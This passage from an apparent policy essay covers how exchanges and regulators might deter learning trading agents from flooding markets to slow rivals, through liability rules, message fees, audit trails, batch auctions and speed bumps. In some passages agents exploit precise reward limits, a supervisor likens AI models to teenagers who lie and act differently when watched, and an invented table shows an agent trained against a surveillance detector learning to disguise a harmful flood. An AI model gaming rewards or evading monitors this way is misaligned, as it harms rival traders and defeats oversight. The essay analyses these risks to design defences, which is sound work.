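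Clearer boundaries would help designers, who can only train an agent to respect a limit they can describe. But an agent can exploit a precise limit. If it loses reward at 1,001 messages per second, it may learn to send exactly 1,000, even if 1,000 is enough to slow a rival at a busy moment. This is probably one reason Cboe wanted both a detailed list and a general duty of good faith. The general duty stops firms from treating everything outside the list as permitted, but it brings back the vagueness that firms complained about.

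Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl went further in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), arguing that opaque, self-learning programs can undermine the tests of both intent and causation on which liability for market abuse traditionally rests. The firm may be unable to explain why its agent acted, and when many agents react to one another, it may be unclear which of them caused the harm. In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), Azzutti proposed a definition of manipulation centred on harm, liability at several levels, and private "bounty hunters" to help the authorities find offenders.

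A definition based on harm would cover a flood of orders that nobody intended, but harm is often the hardest thing to measure. Researchers who studied thousands of bursts on American exchanges could seldom say who had lost money because of them. Bounty hunters would have the same difficulty and might bring many weak cases. It is also easy to exaggerate how opaque these programs are. Byrd's agent was only a small table of numbers, and anyone with a copy and a realistic simulator could run it thousands of times under different conditions, which is impossible with a human trader. Large neural networks are harder to interpret, but investigators could still test how they behave.

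A simpler answer is to place the duty on the firm that deploys the agent. The firm chooses the reward, the action space and the training market, and it keeps the profits, so it is best placed to prevent a flood. The American market access rule, which led to the 2014 penalty for Citadel Securities, already works this way. European law also requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective controls and trading limits.

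SIFMA and PTG's objection to assessing other people's systems also applies here. A duty can meet this objection by relying only on what the firm can observe, such as its own message rate, its share of orders that trade, and whether its bursts coincide with its profits. A more serious problem is that a duty to have controls can become a duty only to document them. A firm could pass an inspection with test results from a simulator in which message floods have no effect.

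It is also unclear who counts as the deploying firm. A small fund might rent an agent from a software company that designed its reward and trained it. Making the fund fully responsible is convenient for the exchange, which has a contract with the fund or its broker, but the fund may be unable to inspect the agent. The fund could refuse to use an agent that its supplier won't let it test, or insist that the supplier share any penalty. Small firms have less power to demand this than large ones, so the duty might push them towards a few big suppliers, and many funds would then run the same agent.

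A duty on the firm combined with liability for serious effects looks like the most practical of these approaches. Intent would still matter, since a firm that knowingly keeps a profitable flood running deserves a harsher penalty than one that failed to notice it.

### What supervisors say

The Bank of England has been among the most outspoken supervisors on the subject. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he asked whether wider use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that "deep trading agents", which their human colleagues may not fully understand, could collude or worsen volatility, and that firms' heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

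In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would usually talk to the firms involved first and then to regulators.

The Bank's tone was more urgent by the following summer. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech in Portugal that June, that "AI is reshaping finance at speed" (Breeden, 2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* quotes her as saying that existing frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it was probably unrealistic to have a human involved in everything an agent does.

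Breeden still insisted that a human must answer for the model, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a report from Hong Kong. The two statements are compatible because a manager can be responsible for an agent's limits and testing, even though nobody can approve individual orders in a market where races last a few microseconds. Breeden also compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. If that is right, a clean test result doesn't prove that a firm's agent will behave on the exchange.

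On 12 November 2026, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* a new warning from Hall that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions as part of its assessment of financial stability, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

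These concerns are mostly about agents that act alike or cooperate too well. An infrastructure attack is nearly the opposite, since one agent gains by making the others worse, and it might not move prices enough to alert anyone watching for a crash. The Bank's research could still help. Breeden, in *Modernising money and markets*, says the Bank is working with international partners to simulate how trading agents interact. Now Finance names the partners as the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. They are studying whether agents would herd, and whether authorities should be able to limit or halt trading across a market when models fail. To reveal message floods, the simulations would need realistic message queues, which a study of herding can do without.

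### How far firms let agents trade

Finance firms now commonly use AI agents, though many of the current uses are in lower-risk areas away from the order book. Banking Exchange cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions by themselves.

Trading seems to be moving more slowly. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Their jobs are at stake, so they are not neutral judges. Relationships also matter far more when a fund manager arranges a large bond trade by telephone than in a race to trade at a stale share price, where no human is involved in the individual trade.

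High-frequency trading firms could adopt learning agents without much visible change. They already let programs send orders unsupervised within fixed limits, and a firm could replace a hand-written rule with a learned one without telling its rivals. An exchange would see the same firm and connections, and perhaps a different pattern of messages.

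## Message limits, surveillance and market designs that remove the gain

An exchange can discourage infrastructure attacks without proving what anyone intended. In the earlier profit condition, charging for messages raises C, the cost of an attack, and better surveillance raises q, the chance of punishment. An exchange can also change how orders trade, so that slowing a rival by a few microseconds no longer brings any gain.

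### Charging for messages

The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders, changes and cancellations a participant sends for each trade it completes. Some exchanges charge for messages above a set ratio. The London Stock Exchange allowed 500 quotes per trade and charged 5 pence for each further order, according to *Stochastic simulation framework for the Limit Order Book using liquidity motivated agents* (2015).

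In the earlier example, twenty meaningless orders put a rival 20 microseconds behind. At 5 pence each, those orders would cost £1. The average London race was worth about £2, so a burst that raises the sender's chance of winning by five percentage points would earn about 10 pence on average. The attack would be profitable only in races worth more than £20. But a firm that makes 1,000 trades a day can send 500,000 orders before the surcharge applies. If its ordinary business uses half of them, it can send 12,500 bursts a day for free.

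A limit on orders per trade therefore restricts firms that trade rarely the most. From 2 April 2012 Borsa Italiana, the Italian exchange, allowed 100 orders per trade in its main share market. The Trade reported that firms paid €0.01 for each excess order if their ratio was up to five times the limit, and higher rates beyond that. In this invented example, the exchange applies the rule to each day separately.

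| | Market maker in a quiet share | Busy firm that sends ten bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 20 | 1,000 |
| Orders sent | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Orders sent only to slow rivals | 0 | 20,000 |
| Free allowance | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Fee | €60 | €0 |

The market maker pays €3 per trade for keeping its prices up to date, while the attacker pays nothing. Counting messages and trades over one second instead of a day would catch the attacker, because a whole day's trades would no longer offset its bursts of messages. But it would also catch honest firms that have to change many prices at once after news.

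A rate cap, which limits messages per second whether or not the firm trades, has the same difficulty. The burst in the earlier quote-stuffing example contained 4,000 messages in ten milliseconds, so it would fit under a limit of 30,000 a second like Eurex's. A cap of 100 per millisecond would stop it, at least on a single connection. But an options market maker would then need 20 milliseconds to withdraw 2,000 quotes, and it can lose a race by less than ten microseconds. The exchange could reduce this problem by letting a firm cancel all its quotes with one message.

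Message fees and caps do little to stop spoofing, which needs relatively few messages. Michael Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders in ten weeks and made $1.4 million. A fee of one euro cent per order would have cost him about €4,500. Message fees also wouldn't stop someone from draining a rival's advertising budget, and people who stuff blocks on a blockchain already pay for the space they use.

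### The fees in Canada and Italy

Several exchanges announced limits on message traffic in early 2012, according to *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, a study for the British government. In Canada the industry's regulator acted instead, and that April it began to base firms' fees on their message traffic as well as their trading (Flanagan, 2012, *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*).

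Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, used the Canadian change to study the effects of algorithmic trading. The number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, and spreads across the market rose by 9%. Institutions paid more to trade immediately, but retail investors did not. Both groups lost more to better-informed traders on their waiting orders.

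The likely reason is that market makers update their orders less often if each update costs money, and charge a wider spread to cover losses on outdated orders. The fee probably hurt honest market making, whether or not it discouraged floods. The 30% drop doesn't show how many of the missing messages had been harmful.

The evidence from Italy is mixed. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared Italian shares with a control group from across Europe. After Italy introduced the fee, the quantity on offer at the quoted prices collapsed in the shares that make up most Italian trading, and each trade moved the price further. Spreads didn't change, and the control group showed no similar decline. A pension fund buying 50,000 shares would have noticed the difference, though a small investor might not have.

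In *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, by contrast, Capelle-Blancard (2015) found that neither the Italian fee nor a later tax on share trades had a meaningful impact. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Friederich and Payne also found no change in spreads, so anyone who looked only at spreads would conclude that the fee did nothing. Even Capelle-Blancard's more favorable result is a weak argument for the fee, because a charge with no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility was probably not protecting traders from much.

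An exchange could try to spare market makers by exempting orders that stay in the book long enough for others to trade with them. That would help in quiet shares, but in fast markets a genuine quote may also last only a few milliseconds.

### What an exchange and a regulator can see

An exchange sees every message that reaches its gateways, along with when it arrived and which member sent it. It generally can't see what the same member is doing elsewhere, and if the member is a broker, the exchange may not know which customer is behind an order.

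Suppose a trader uses one broker to flood an exchange with orders and another broker to sell at outdated prices on a second exchange. The first exchange sees thousands of orders that earn nothing, and the second sees a few well-timed sales, so neither has much reason to suspect a connection.

American regulators' older system for requesting trading records from brokers covers only completed trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the system's records contain no orders, order changes or cancellations. They would therefore omit a flood of cancelled orders and most of a spoofer's false orders.

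The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) fills this gap. It is American regulators' only source of order-level information across markets. Exchanges and brokers report each step of an order, from its arrival to its cancellation or execution, and the CAT links the steps under one identification number. It can also generate a code for each customer, so an investigator can follow that customer across brokers and exchanges. In the example, the code would connect the flood to the sales.

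The CAT, however, does not contain customers' names. The SEC ended the collection of customer and account details in January 2026, so an investigator who finds a suspicious code must ask the broker whose it is. This slows an investigation but does not prevent it. A trader who controls two companies may also look like two unrelated customers.

The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, which have a different regulator. If a trader flooded a stock exchange and took the profit in Chicago futures, the CAT would record only the flooding. It would probably also miss malformed packets like those at Eurex, because they never become orders. The CAT also doesn't measure how long a rival's feed handler took to process a burst of quotes.

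Timing is another weakness. Rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is 10,000 times the ten-microsecond margin of a typical race. An investigator could use the records to identify who sent a burst, but couldn't tell from the firms' own time stamps whose message left first. That would require the exchange's log of arrivals, which doesn't record how long a message spent in transit.

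### Who should run the audit trail

The CAT is expensive, partly because of the volume of traffic it monitors. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 included an estimate of about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, or roughly 611 billion per trading day. Options quotes grew even faster, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after savings, was about $156 million.

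In April 2026 the SEC asked the public what to do about the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* notes that the questions included whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail" and whether the SEC should own and operate the CAT. FINRA (2026) replied that a consolidated record is important to market integrity and resilience.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, gave his own view in a letter that August to the committee that runs the CAT (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). He had asked his staff to draft a rule under which exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chose, and the CAT's existing technology would stay in use. Atkins said investors and firms wanted the SEC to take more responsibility, and he expected the transition to last until late 2027.

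The SEC formally proposed the takeover on 20 November. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system, and that the plan aims to cut annual costs by more than $100 million. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

Firms would still report substantially the same data, which matters most for catching attacks. Exchanges would also need continued access, because they are often the first to investigate a suspicious burst. Legis1 reports that Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access for all the self-regulatory bodies. Putting one agency in charge may simplify decisions, but paying for the system from the federal budget exposes it to arguments in Congress unrelated to market abuse.

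### Training an agent against a detector

A firm might hope to avoid trouble by training its agent with a surveillance program, as Byrd did. His reward formula multiplies profit by one minus the detector's score. This invented example uses that formula to show how an agent could learn to disguise an attack instead of giving it up.

| Strategy | Profit | Detector score | Reward | Rivals' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
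| Honest trading | £50 | 0 | £50 | £0 |
| A familiar kind of message flood | £100 | 0.9 | £10 | £200 |
| The same flood, spread over several shares | £80 | 0.1 | £72 | £200 |

Without the detector, the agent would learn the familiar flood, which the exchange would probably catch. Because of the detector, the agent instead learns to spread the flood out. Rivals lose just as much, but the detector's low score makes the agent look honest.

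A firm that keeps the detector out of the reward can still select for agents that the detector misses. This happens if it trains 100 agents, discards those that its compliance software flags and deploys the most profitable of the rest.

An exchange can make this harder by keeping its detectors secret and changing them occasionally. It can also measure the harm directly, for example by recording how long other firms' messages wait behind an agent's messages at the gateway. An agent can improve that figure only by causing less delay there, though it might still cause delay somewhere the exchange doesn't measure, such as inside a rival's computer.

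Detection also has little effect on conduct that carries no penalty, such as the block stuffing in Fomo3D.

### What speed was worth in London

The remaining approach is to remove the gain from a small delay. The London study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill gives the best measure of how much money depends on such delays. The most common winning margin in races to trade was 5 to 10 microseconds, but some margins were much larger, so the average was 79 microseconds.

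Each prize was small, but the races together made up about a fifth of all trading volume in the FTSE 350 index. Their profits came to 0.53 basis points of total trading, or £53 for every £1 million traded, according to the NBER summary. The researchers estimate that eliminating these races could cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They also extrapolate the profits to about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, but this figure is less certain because it is based on 43 days of trading on one exchange.

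These profits exist because the exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

### Trading in batches

In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. They complained that continuous trading encourages a wasteful "arms race for speed", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How speed bumps are curbing high frequency traders*.

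A frequent batch auction works as follows:

1. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, for example a tenth of a second each.
2. During an interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders, which the exchange keeps hidden.
3. At the end, the exchange adds up the orders and finds the price at which supply meets demand.
4. Everyone who trades in that auction gets the same price, and orders that arrived early in the interval have no advantage over those that arrived late.
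5. The exchange publishes the result, and unfilled orders wait for the next auction unless their owners cancel them.

Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at £10.01 when news makes them worth £10.10. In a continuous market, two fast firms try to buy the shares while the market maker tries to cancel the offer. If one of the fast firms arrives first, it gains 9 pence a share, or £9 in total, at the market maker's expense.

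In a batch auction, the market maker can cancel its quote at any time before the interval ends. If it doesn't, the fast firms have to compete on price. Suppose firm A bids up to £10.09 for 100 shares and firm B bids up to £10.08 for another 100. An investor is also offering 50 shares at £10.05.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.01 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
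| £10.05 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| £10.08 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| £10.09 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

The price is £10.08, the highest at which all 150 shares can trade. Firm A gets 100 shares and firm B gets 50. The market maker loses £2 instead of £9, and neither buyer gains anything by being first.

A burst that delays a rival by ten microseconds now matters only if the rival's message would have arrived in the last ten microseconds of the interval. If messages arrive evenly over an interval of a tenth of a second, the chance of that is one in 10,000.

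Only the fastest firms can react to news that arrives in the last ten microseconds of an interval, so critics object that the race will move to the end of each interval. But when news arrives at random, it arrives that late only once in 10,000 times.

However, messages may not arrive evenly, because many traders may wait until the last moment to use the latest information. Their messages would then form a queue just before the deadline. A fixed deadline also lets an attacker predict when a flood will do the most damage. A burst that creates a four-millisecond backlog at the end of a 100-millisecond interval could shut out everything that rivals send in the last 4% of the interval. The winner of Fomo3D used a deadline in much the same way.

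The exchange can defend against this by counting a message as on time if it reaches the edge of the network before the deadline, even if the matching engine processes it later. It could also vary the length of the intervals slightly. Neither measure helps a rival whose own computers are overloaded or one who has been reading false prices for several seconds.

Batch auctions make some spoofing riskier, because other traders can't see a new order until it has been through an auction in which it might trade. But a false order placed far enough from the market price will usually go unfilled, and if the exchange then publishes it, it can mislead others during the next interval. An agent that moves prices with genuine trades, such as the one that learned to pump and dump, could also keep doing so across a series of auctions.

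The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched in the opposite direction on 23 March 2020, from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. The change came during the pandemic market panic, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after would be weak evidence about the effects of auctions. Taiwan's intervals were also dozens of times longer than a tenth of a second. Longer intervals make small delays even less valuable, but traders have to wait longer while prices change elsewhere.

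### Deliberate delays

Some exchanges keep continuous trading and add a delay, called a speed bump. The American exchange IEX, which introduced the idea in 2013, holds every incoming and outgoing message for 350 microseconds.

IEX delays messages from outside firms by 350 microseconds. If two of these firms race for an ordinary order, the delay doesn't change which one arrives first, so a firm that has slowed its rival by ten microseconds still wins. The delay mainly protects orders whose price IEX adjusts automatically to follow the wider market. IEX can update these orders without waiting, so when prices change elsewhere, it can correct an old price before a fast trader's message arrives.

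The evidence on IEX is fairly encouraging. In *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, Zhu studied the period when IEX joined the national market in stages. Liquidity improved across the market, prices reflected information better, and fast traders picked off fewer outdated quotes. The improvement was clearer in shares that trade heavily on IEX, so IEX is more likely to have been the cause.

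NYSE American introduced a very similar delay in 2017, but Zhu found that it had little effect on prices or liquidity. Its designated market makers, firms that commit to support trading in particular shares, benefited most. Zhu attributes the different results at IEX and NYSE American to details of their designs, so the length of the delay can't explain why IEX's version worked. The theory isn't settled either, since Zhu's model predicts that a speed bump improves price discovery but reduces liquidity.

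Zhu describes a study by Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov, which found that trading costs fell when storms interrupted the fastest traders' microwave links. This supports the case for reducing speed advantages. It also means that slowing a few firms can leave everyone else better off, so an investigator can't rule out an attack just because the market as a whole was working well.

IEX has less than 3% of American share trading, but its prices count towards the national best price, so its delay affects other exchanges. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026) reports that in June the SEC proposed to drop the rule against trading at a worse price than the national best. Without the rule, traders could more easily ignore an exchange with a delay, which could shrink both the benefits and the side effects of the delay.

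Delays that apply to only some messages are more controversial. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan for a four-millisecond delay on Cboe's EDGA exchange. The delay would have applied to anyone trying to trade with market makers, but not to the market makers' cancellations. The SEC called the plan discriminatory, according to Zhu.

Order delays can go wrong, as they did on Canada's TSX Alpha. From 2015 the exchange delayed orders by a random one to three milliseconds but let some firms pay to avoid the wait. Those firms could watch a large investor trade on other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the investor's order arrived. UNSW BusinessThink reports that firms cancelled close to 80% of the quantity initially on display during trading events, up from 20% before the change. Market makers elsewhere were left with more of the large orders that tend to cost them money,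 so they widened their spreads.

A random delay that nobody can avoid would make small speed advantages almost worthless. If each message waits between one and three milliseconds, a firm with a ten-microsecond head start wins a two-way race only 50.5% of the time. But a firm could improve its odds by sending several copies of an order in case one gets a short delay. Ten copies would beat a rival's single message about 91% of the time, so the random delay would encourage firms to flood the exchange with messages unless all of a firm's messages got the same delay.
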